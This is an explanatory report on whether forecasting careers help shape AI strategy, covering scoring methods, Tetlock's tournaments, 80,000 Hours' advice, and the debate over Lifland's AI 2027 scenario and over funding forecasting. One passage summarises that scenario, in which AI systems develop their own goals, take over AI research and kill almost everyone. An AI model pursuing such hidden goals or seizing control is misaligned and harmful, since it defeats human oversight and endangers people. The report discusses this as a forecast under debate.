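# Is professional forecasting a high-impact career for people who want to influence AI strategy?

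## What do professional forecasters do, and why has the work been recommended as a career?

Judgmental forecasting means using human reasoning to estimate the probability of a defined event when data alone cannot provide the answer. A bank can predict loan defaults from its past loans, but there is no comparable record for predicting whether a country will leave the eurozone or when an AI system will first do a researcher's job. Some people make a living by producing such estimates, studying how to produce them well, or getting institutions to use them.

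Professional forecasting attracts people who want to influence AI strategy, which means choosing what governments, companies, funders and researchers should do to make advanced AI go well. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends part of this work. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Several successful forecasters think the work is overrated compared with direct research and policy work on AI. They and 80,000 Hours disagree about the value of forecasting jobs and of forecasting skill in other jobs, and someone could value the skill highly while thinking little of the jobs.

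### How forecasters keep score

Most forecasting organisations follow a format that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested and popularised. Organisers write questions precise enough that anyone can later check the answer. Many people give probabilities, which the organisers combine, and after the event the organisers score each person's accuracy. Superforecasters are people whose scores rank among the best in large tournaments. In a prediction market, people instead bet on the event, and the price serves as the combined probability.

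The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. Its two-outcome form adds the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it does not happen". If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, both probabilities are off by 0.3, so the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

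A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 podcast interview, Tetlock gives the example of a forecaster in a city where it rains 60% of the time who predicts 60% every day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.48 (lower is better), hardly better than saying 50% every day. Someone who says 95% before each wet day and 5% before each dry one scores 0.005. Forecasters call this ability to tell wet days from dry ones resolution, and Tetlock considers it at least as important as calibration.

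Much of the accuracy comes from how organisers combine individual forecasts. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, recorded at the effective altruism conference EA Global the same year, Tetlock asked the audience to imagine five advisers who each put the chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound at 70%. If each adviser relies on a different kind of evidence, the combined probability should be higher than 70%, because each estimate leaves out the others' evidence. His team's algorithm would have raised it to roughly 85%. This step is known as extremising, and it occasionally went badly wrong. *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* (Collins, 2018) reproduces Tetlock's account of entering the tournament himself. He would have placed second among the superforecasters if he had copied the algorithm, but he adjusted some of its forecasts and came in at about 35th.

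### The paid work

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, researches forecasting methods. According to 80,000 Hours' *Forecasting Research Institute* page, the institute's staff write forecasting questions about complex, long-run topics, look for ways to handle questions that nobody can ever resolve, and test forecasting tools with policymakers and nonprofits. Metaculus runs a public platform that collects and combines predictions. Good Judgment, a company Tetlock cofounded, and the Swift Centre sell forecasts and advice to clients. The AI Futures Project, where the forecaster Eli Lifland works, estimates AI timelines (when AI will reach given levels of ability) and writes scenarios, which are long, reasoned accounts of how events could unfold. Sentinel, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere helped found, gives early warning of possible global catastrophes.

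The Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst* posting, listed in 2026, offers $70,000 to $130,000 for remote work. These analysts design surveys, do background research, turn complicated topics into questions that people can forecast, and write up the results as papers or policy briefs. The institute's *Data Analyst and Senior Data Analyst* posting offers the same range for people who run the statistics and help design experiments. In August 2026, the *Open Roles* page of the forecasting company FutureSearch listed openings for a chief operating officer, a director of partnerships, a director of strategic projects and a head of product. In an older hiring round, Metaculus wanted, among others, an AI Forecasting Lead to develop its agenda on AI and an analyst to manage projects for government partners.

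Hardly any professional forecasting work consists of producing probabilities all day. Good Judgment does have a network of superforecasters who answer clients' questions, but the forecasters in Tetlock's original tournament were volunteers in a research project. One commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, recalled that the volunteers received $150 in gift cards for twelve months' work.

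### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In *Forecasting research and implementation*, 80,000 Hours rates forecasting as a "Recommended" career, meaning it may be a well-suited person's best way to have a social impact. It based the rating on a "medium-depth investigation". 80,000 Hours argues that a handful of people in governments and other institutions make judgement calls on war, emerging technology and catastrophic risk, and that rigorous forecasting can reduce the known flaws in human judgement. It adds that better foresight in important institutions would help with almost every other problem.

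One route into this work is to develop new techniques for forecasting and decision-making and test existing ones, most likely in a behavioural science laboratory after a PhD. The other is to get the best techniques adopted in important organisations, by working in government, as a consultant, or as a journalist or public advocate. Neither route consists of answering forecasting questions for a living, and 80,000 Hours does not include forecasting accuracy in its tests of fit. It asks whether the reader could get a job in a relevant part of government, knows how to influence choices within a bureaucracy, could enter a relevant PhD programme at a top-30 school, and could contribute to the research questions.

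The recommended employers include Good Judgment; Metaculus; AI Impacts, which studies progress in machine intelligence; the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes forecasting software; and The Decision Lab, a behavioural consultancy. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has closed its Forecasting Fund, is also on the list. 80,000 Hours discloses that it has received funding from Coefficient Giving. The list omits the Forecasting Research Institute, although it clearly fits the research route.

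The adoption route has a discouraging precedent. The US intelligence community paid for large experiments in crowd forecasting and ran its own internal prediction market. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) examined why it made negligible use of the results in its reporting even though the programmes had performed well. Someone who takes this route is therefore relying on their ability to change an organisation, because accurate forecasts alone will not be enough.

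In September 2026 the review was still online and 80,000 Hours still described the career in it as "one of our priority paths". But forecasting was not among the eight AI-focused careers in the site's menu in June 2026, which included governance, technical safety research, security and macrostrategy research. The closest to forecasting is macrostrategy research, which 80,000 Hours covers in a newer and more thorough review, written by Zershaaneh Qureshi in April 2026 after an "in-depth investigation". *Macrostrategy research* describes work on the largest open questions about the future, such as how a period of explosive AI progress might play out or which neglected risks deserve attention. It lists the AI Futures Project, the best-known producer of AI scenarios, as a place to do this work. Qureshi estimates that only dozens of people do AI-relevant macrostrategy research full time, and warns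 that jobs are few, that researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality, and that they may have less influence on decision makers than people in AI governance. Qureshi says forecasting skill "can be helpful" but is not always essential, and that excellence at original research and a strong understanding of AI matter more.

### The case from Tetlock's research

Much of the enthusiasm for forecasting as a career goes back to the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a four-year forecasting tournament. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the tournament and asked questions on topics such as the Syrian civil war and Spanish bond yields. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts quotes the team's claim that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.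 Individual skill was part of the reason. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years and found that good forecasters tended to stay good.

In the 2019 interview, Tetlock said that finding the best forecasters and putting them in teams gave an advantage of about 40% over the plain average of ordinary participants. Training and teamwork gave about 10% each, and the aggregation algorithms about 25%. He called these figures "stylized facts", and they overlap because the algorithms rely on the best forecasters. He also reported that the best forecasters can distinguish between 10 and 15 degrees of uncertainty on the tournament's questions. He thought this answered the common objection that political events are unique and so have no probabilities. If people can forecast hundreds of supposedly unique events with good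 calibration, the events have more in common than the objectors suppose.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Philip Tetlock for 80,000 Hours, gave several reasons for the organisation's interest in forecasting. It helps to know what AI systems will be able to do at different times, and Wiblin thought Tetlock's lessons offered as good a chance as any of producing sensible estimates. People who care about generations far in the future also struggle to find actions with lasting effects, and he thought a general improvement in humanity's foresight was a good guess at one. He also pointed out that people tend to round a 1% risk down to zero, even though a catastrophe with a 1% chance may deserve ten times the attention of one with a 0.1% chance.

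Tetlock was more cautious about these uses. Nearly all the tournament questions resolved within a year, and the longest ran for 18 to 24 months. He expected any advantage at five to ten years to be small and shrinking, because chance events compound. He thought his findings were most likely to fail at sharp breaks in history, and transformative AI, if it comes, would be such a break. Wiblin replied that some quantities, such as computing power, follow trends that one can extend for decades, though he agreed that it is far harder to predict when AI will become transformative. For rare catastrophes, Tetlock had only partial remedies, such as checking that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

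For long-range questions about AI, he proposed that experts name early events that would be more likely if the world were on the way to some distant outcome, and that forecasters predict those events. Each event has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is if the world is on that path than if it is not. One set of questions in his EA Global talk concerned widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. Experts assigned a ratio of 2.5 to the event that a humanoid robot would complete an army navigation course without a tether by 2020. If that happened, someone who had put the chance of such warfare at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would raise it to about 38%, or odds of 2.5 to 4. The method gives forecasters feedback within a few years, but the inference about the distant outcome is only as good as the experts' ratios, which nobody can score in time.

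When Wiblin asked how others could contribute, Tetlock called for a second generation of tournaments rather than more full-time forecasters. These tournaments would reward people for inventing good questions as well as for accurate answers, and would tie both to policy. The forecasters he was recruiting were volunteers or, in one case, modestly paid players of a strategy game. He told the EA Global audience that he was not sure superforecasting was "ready for prime-time applications" such as choosing which problems to work on. He also expected resistance from institutions, where a senior China analyst with forty years' experience, for example, has little to gain from a contest that a 25-year-old might win. Wiblin admitted that 80,000 Hours had few success stories in this line of work besides Tetlock and his associates.

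### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts?

The best-known claim for superforecasting is that amateurs using the internet made better forecasts than professionals with access to classified information. The introduction to the first interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* (2017), says the project beat thousands of people in the intelligence services who had such access. A 2013 *Washington Post* column put the margin at about 30%.

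*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, 2022) traces the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. That study compared the intelligence community's internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and the algorithm was 34.7% more accurate. The algorithm combined forecasts from a large pool of ordinary participants and some superforecasters, weighting people by past accuracy and then extremising the result. The analysts had only a thinly traded market to combine their forecasts. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the margin therefore seems to come from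 how the forecasts were combined. The project has also said, in a remark quoted by AI Impacts, that superforecasters beat its own public market by about the same margin, 25 or 30 percent, which fits this reading.

Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, concede in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. They offer an indirect comparison, in which a market made up of superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. This is weak evidence, because the comparison spans different years and different questions. It is also unclear whether the study tested analysts on subjects they knew well. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the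 rouble. Analysts seem to do well in their own fields. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports into numbers and found very good calibration, with a tendency to underconfidence.

There are few other comparisons. In their review, technicalities and colleagues are 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but found little evidence that they beat experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. For AI, the reviewers lean towards thinking, with 40% confidence, that technical knowledge improves forecasts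 significantly, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how such models behave. They suggest recruiting machine learning professionals who are keen on forecasting, and relying less on generalists with good tournament records.

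## What did Eli Lifland and Nuño Sempere do with their forecasting skill?

Eli Lifland and Nuño Sempere became known as forecasters on the team Samotsvety. With Misha Yagudin, who runs the research consultancy Arb, they competed in CSET-Foretell, a technology and security tournament started by a Georgetown University think tank and later renamed INFER. The organisers ranked teams by relative Brier score, which compares a team's errors with those of other participants. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the team did better than the typical forecaster. By Samotsvety's own account, it won in 2020 with -0.912, against -0.062 for the runner-up, and in 2021 with -3.259, against -0.889. A group of "Pro Forecasters" scored -0.267 in 2021. In early 2024, Lifland ranked first and Sempere second in the all-time individual ranking.

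Their margins were smaller but still clear on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Lifland's Brier score, which measures forecasting error, was 0.23 against a median of 0.301, and Sempere's was 0.206 against a median of 0.29. Each score was roughly a quarter lower than the median.

Neither of them went on to answer tournament questions for a living.

### Lifland's move to scenarios

Lifland worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and cofounded Sage, which makes forecasting tools and interactive explainers about AI, according to *Eli Lifland*, his profile at the research training programme MATS. He still advises Sage but works mainly at the AI Futures Project.

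In spring 2026 he explained why he had switched. Tetlock-style forecasting excited him much less than work that takes deep thinking and is valuable mainly for things like new frameworks. His examples of such work were *AI 2027* and the long AI reports from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He agreed that Tetlock-style forecasting had a poor record of usefulness so far, though he expected it to become more useful for AI under certain conditions.

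*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. AI systems speed up AI research through 2026 and come close to automating all coding at a fictional company, OpenBrain, in early 2027. China steals the company's model. Later that year, as the systems take over the research, they show signs of having their own goals. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. If they keep racing, the AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027, and it kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

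On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. He wrote the first draft of the AI 2027 scenario in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had the overall vision for it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

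Probabilities played a smaller part than one might expect from a team that included a champion forecaster. The team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the story. Its forecasts of when AI would reach each level came later and mostly explained its reasoning, because moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. To decide what goals the AI would have, the team listed hypotheses and chose the one it thought most likely, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. He accepts that nearly every specific detail is improbable. The team wanted the main points to be its best guesses and the rest to be concrete enough for people to argue with.

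There is good evidence that the scenario reached people. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that some people were entering AI safety because of it. The AI Futures Project also lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The newsletter NextWave AI mentions reports that Vice President JD Vance alluded to the scenario, but that is second-hand. None of this shows that the scenario changed a particular decision. Lifland was disappointed that so few people built on the scenario with good work of their own. Some critics did find faults in the timelines model behind it, and he changed the model in response to some of their criticisms.

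### The trouble with the dates

A former number one on the prediction market site Manifold objected in 2026 that the scenario's aggressive predictions would turn out wrong even with twice the time, and that AI safety people would look like the boy who cried wolf. Examples included the predictions that most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027 and that a robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

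Lifland replied that he was "quite worried" about this too, but very unsure how large the effect would be. He guessed that many people would still give the authors some credit if the OpenBrain prediction came true in 2030. Readers so far had mostly asked whether the world was moving in the scenario's direction, and he expected large benefits to remain even if the loss of credibility was serious. He still saw about a one-in-three chance that robots would take over a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032.

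The title *AI 2027* contributed to the trouble because it named the year the team thought most likely, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work) was 2028 at publication and later slipped to 2030. The press reported the change, for example in TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts was harsher. It noted that uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the people developing it, had reached only 17% of the prediction by the team's own estimate, and argued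 that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply on the same page, apparently from the team, pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a system that an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier still.

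Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a big change to their forecasts on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

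This makes the scenario's dates look much less reckless than they did at the start of the year. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, and the authors could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. METR's report was their biggest single reason for changing their minds, so the forecast depended heavily on someone else's measurements.

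### Sempere's move to early warning

Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he built Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms. By 2023 he was consulting independently through his own company. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, he describes it as a "very profitable" business in estimation and evaluation, and he put some of his own money into Sentinel. Forecasting skill can evidently earn good money from private clients, though one consultant's success is little evidence of how many others could do the same.

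Sentinel grew partly out of frustration over the war in Ukraine. About two weeks before Russia invaded in 2022, Sempere and Yagudin foresaw the invasion and made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, but they did not manage to get enough people out or affect the outcome. Samotsvety's estimates of the risk of nuclear war went better, and people told the group that the estimates were useful for making decisions. Sempere took up an earlier proposal by Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech for a standing emergency team and made it smaller and cheaper.

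Sentinel's main product is a weekly brief on events that could escalate into global catastrophes. Software searches news and social media, and forecasters judge which events matter and how likely they are to get worse. In *Sentinel*, rai and Sempere (2025) report that the organisation ran on about $300,000 a year in November 2025. It paid five part-time forecasters about $85,000 a year in total, which is below market rates. Sempere and rai thought forecasters were generally better value part-time.

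The newsletter then had 3,936 subscribers, up from 552 a year earlier. Only 39 paid, but everything was free to read. Sentinel says its readers include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government. It is less clear what those readers do with the brief. Sentinel had warning of Iran's strikes on Israel both a week ahead and a day ahead, and it convened its emergency team, but no action followed. In 2025 it put less effort into emergency response because it lacked money, although rai and Sempere say that much of its impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a crisis. They estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11, and admit that this may be too optimistic.

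### Where Sempere thinks forecasting fails on AI

The Sentinel project also reflects Sempere's doubts about forecasting AI over long periods, which he set out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023). One problem is that short-term scores can reward the wrong habits. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. On the two-outcome Brier score, a forecaster who says 2% receives a penalty of 0.0008 in every quiet year, while one who says 0% receives none. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the first forecaster ends with a total penalty of 1.96 and the second with 2.00. The better forecaster finishes slightly ahead but trails for the first 49 years, during which anyone who picked advisers by their scores would have picked the wrong one.

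He also thinks AI forecasting has drifted away from questions that inform decisions. Metaculus, for instance, asked about the number of language-processing papers that researchers would post by 2030 and the price of graphics chips. A question about whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed would be more relevant to a decision, but it is much harder to write well. Even basic terms are ambiguous, and Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to use the answer.

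Sempere seems most worried by the objection that forecasters may not have thought of the right hypothesis at all, in which case more careful probabilities would not help. He points out that observers in general, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in particular, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives, especially punditry, though he would expect a brilliant theorist on a good day to do better. He has found it more meaningful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that includes predictions than to produce probabilities alone, which is close to Lifland's view.

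Lifland and Sempere disagree about scenarios. Sempere and rai argue that the AI Futures Project reasons from the top down, which has a poor record when a forecast depends on many conditions. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the one before, comes true about 11% of the time. They expect some surprise from outside the model, such as public anger over data centres' water use slowing AI down, or drones mattering before language models do. Lifland can accept the arithmetic, since he never expected the details to hold. He does need the broad outline to hold, and the November update is some evidence that it has, at least on the speed of AI research. The update doesn't yet provide evidence about whether the systems will be misaligned or how governments will react.

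### Does forecasting find talented people?

Some supporters of forecasting argue instead that tournaments and prediction markets identify able people, who then do important work elsewhere. They cite Lifland and Joel Becker, another former number one on Manifold, who joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up software developers. A third example is Peter Wildeford, who started the research organisation Rethink Priorities and is now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One supporter argued that when money is plentiful and good people are scarce, finding them may be worth the cost even if the forecasts themselves achieve nothing.

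People remember these names because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. A proper test would follow everyone with a high score and compare them with equally able people who never forecast, but the supporters offer nothing like that. Samotsvety's member list is a slightly fairer sample, but tiny. Of the sixteen forecasters on it, whose profiles mostly date from 2023, only Lifland and a doctoral student in machine learning described AI as their main work or study. The others included a finance professional, a data scientist and a former public health doctor who had moved into biosecurity. At least one more, Tolga Bilge, has since gone into AI policy.

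The same ability could also explain both their forecasting scores and their careers. Someone who reads widely, reasons well with numbers and admits mistakes will probably do well at both forecasting and research, whichever they do first. Mellers and colleagues found that good forecasters tend to stay good, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out that practice helps. Employers can use forecasting scores to identify able people even if forecasting teaches nothing, but someone deciding whether to spend two years on tournaments needs to know whether it would improve their skills.

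A high forecasting rank does seem to lead to some opportunities. When Alexander introduced the scenario's team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he described Lifland as a superforecaster ranked first on what had become RAND's forecasting platform. A lawyer who was among the best forecasters on Metaculus has said that nothing else would have led to work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The lawyer went on to co-write a report there on robot production. The sceptic from Manifold objected that this was a forecasting job, but the lawyer answered that most of the report was research and data collection. A high rank is probably most useful to people who, like this lawyer, have no other credentials in the field.

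Kokotajlo got noticed without a leaderboard ranking. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. Lifland's advice to newcomers on AXRP is closer to this route than to his own route through tournaments. He suggests writing a critique of someone else's work on AI, or explaining why one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model is wrong. When he was starting out, he found it most useful to review other people's work, including Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI could take off.

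## Have forecasts changed AI decisions enough to rival research and policy work?

While he was still competing in tournaments, Lifland set out the conditions for a crowd's forecasts to improve decisions about AI strategy. Someone has to ask questions whose answers bear on an important decision, the forecasts have to be accurate, and the decision-makers have to trust them and be willing to act on them.

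Even an excellent forecast may not change a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose a funder can back programme A, which does 100 units of good if advanced AI comes early and 20 if it comes late, or programme B, which does 40 if AI comes early and 60 if it comes late. If p is the probability that AI comes early, A does 20 + 80p units of good on average and B does 60 − 20p, so A is better whenever p is above 40%. If the funder starts at 60% and a team of forecasters persuades it that 50% is right, it still chooses A. If the team persuades it that 30% is right, A does 44 units on average and B does 54, so the funder switches to B and gains 10 units.

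If the funder thinks beforehand that there is a one-in-five chance the forecast will be 30%, and expects to stay with A otherwise, the forecast is worth 2 on average, minus its cost. A bad forecast can do harm, because the funder loses 20 if it moves to B when 60% was right. If the funder's director is committed to A for other reasons, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing.

Many real forecasting questions have little bearing on decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, which closed in February 2026, gives the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%. The election matters, but most organisations would do nothing differently after that change. The funder preferred conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of emissions under a particular carbon tax. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, an essay on the forum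 LessWrong, describes the mismatch as strategists asking "should we do X?" and forecasters answering "will Y happen?"

People who have tried to get forecasts used disagree about what usually prevents it. Lifland had seen keen organisations fail to get useful forecasts, so he doubted that unwilling decision-makers were the main obstacle within effective altruism. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress was among the best-funded attempts he knew of, but each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters, who explained little of their reasoning. The rankings rewarded forecasters for making quick guesses on many questions and for keeping their reasoning to themselves, since others moved towards Lifland's numbers whenever he explained them.

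The founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting software for twenty years, blames the customers. His companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He says those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part, or because leaders ignored accurate forecasts that would have forced them to admit a mistake or give up some control, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it fits what happened in the US intelligence community. Both men may be right about their own clients, since funders in effective altruism like probabilities but get poor ones, and large bureaucracies can buy good forecasts and then ignore them.

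### The case for defunding forecasting

In spring 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, the former number one on Manifold who had criticised *AI 2027*, posted a broader critique on the EA Forum, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026). He argues that donors have spent a great deal on forecasting without getting any results. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. He also has other interests in the question, since he works at the AI company Mechanize and makes grants for animal welfare, one of the causes he compares favourably with forecasting.

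He puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at close to $100 million. Records from the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), account for about half of that. In July 2025 it listed 31 forecasting grants worth just over $44 million. By one forum commenter's count, its forecasting fund gave $15.9 million in all of 2025. The July figure already includes $10.08 million of that, which Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* dates to February. Adding the rest brings the total to about $50 million by the end of 2025.

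Some of Abramovitch's figures are also on the high side. He says the Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions, but its recorded grants come to about $17.5 million, including the $6.3 million in *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* and a later $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts. Metaculus received $11.9 million across the five grants that Open Philanthropy lists. He says Sage received millions for forecasting tools, but two grants that Open Philanthropy describes come to $1.1 million, and half of that paid for public explainers about AI. The head of the Swift Centre objected that his organisation had never received millions and earns most of its income from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction.

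The rest of the $100 million would have to come from other funders, investments in companies such as Manifold, or AI grants that count as forecasting only under a broad definition. But the argument still holds at $50 million, which is enough that donors should expect some results.

#### Has anyone made a better decision?

Abramovitch finds hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. Among the results of other work, he cites hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI legislation that has passed or nearly passed.

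Josh Rosenberg, who discloses that he runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest reply. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, Rosenberg (2026) says the institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, the rules they set themselves for handling more capable models. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies, though most of the details are confidential. He concedes that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

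His best public example is a grant programme for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. The institute had run a tournament on existential risk in which forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for better tests. Rosenberg says the institute was told its work played a part, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

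This case meets all of Lifland's conditions, since the forecast bore on a decision and the people making it trusted the forecast and acted on it. But the funder was also the institute's main patron, so the case is weak evidence that anyone else wants such forecasts. We also can't easily say what would have happened without the forecast, since plenty of people in AI could see that the old tests were running out.

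The confidential work drew sharper objections. One commenter thought the companies' scaling policies were poor or ignored, so the institute could claim little credit for them. It might have made them worse, the commenter added, because superforecasters in its tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 1%. Rosenberg answered that the institute's advice to companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for an estimate of what a changed decision was worth in dollars and how much more likely the institute had made the change. That is the right calculation, but Rosenberg did not provide it publicly. He says funders have seen the case studies and judged their value. He promised a fuller account of the institute's impact, which does not seem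 to have appeared by early December 2026.

Rosenberg also argues that forecasts about AI timelines shape careers, public debate and company strategy. One of his examples is the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. Such forecasts do seem to matter. In the 2024 discussion of Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, one commenter guessed that work on AI timelines had moved more altruistic money in recent years than any other single piece of research. But Amodei is not a professional forecaster, and the most influential work on timelines has tended to be long reports and scenarios like *AI 2027*. These examples support the case for thinking hard about the future of AI, which is much broader than what most forecasting organisations do.

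*Powerful Predictions*, an essay on forecasting and AI policy, gives a clearer example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its strategy in 2023 because AI seemed likely to arrive before its alignment research could succeed. However, an organisation can reach that view without employing a forecaster. The essay also cites a report in which Epoch AI says it supported the British technology ministry and a European Commission research centre in 2023. This shows that Epoch AI had access to officials, but not whether they decided anything differently. The essay suggests that explicit forecasting is unusual in AI policy, but that officials may use forecasts without showing it. If so, some of forecasting's influence will go unrecorded.

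#### Is forecasting a tool looking for a problem?

Abramovitch compares forecasting enthusiasts to promoters of blockchain, who start with a technology and then search for a use. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, the money would go to teams answering important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software. Sempere (2026) similarly argues in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets struggle to connect with real decisions and so may end up as casinos. He discloses that a grant related to his newsletter will not be renewed.

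The head of the Swift Centre agrees that too much money went to platforms and research, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody has paid to bring forecasting to decision-makers. The centre's income comes from such work, so he has an obvious interest in this view. He says the centre has helped frontier AI companies with decisions and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy, and that he is about to join an influential committee on secondment. One commenter suspected that helping AI companies does more harm than good, but said they knew too little to be sure.

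Open Philanthropy gave nearly $8 million to a University of Maryland laboratory for two forecasting platforms meant to answer policymakers' questions, so "nobody has paid" is too strong. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which took part in some of the projects these donors funded, says $8 million does not go far in Washington. He says a supplier needs former senior officials to make introductions, and contracting then takes months or proves impossible. He may well be right, but his account also makes the work look like a poor use of donors' money.

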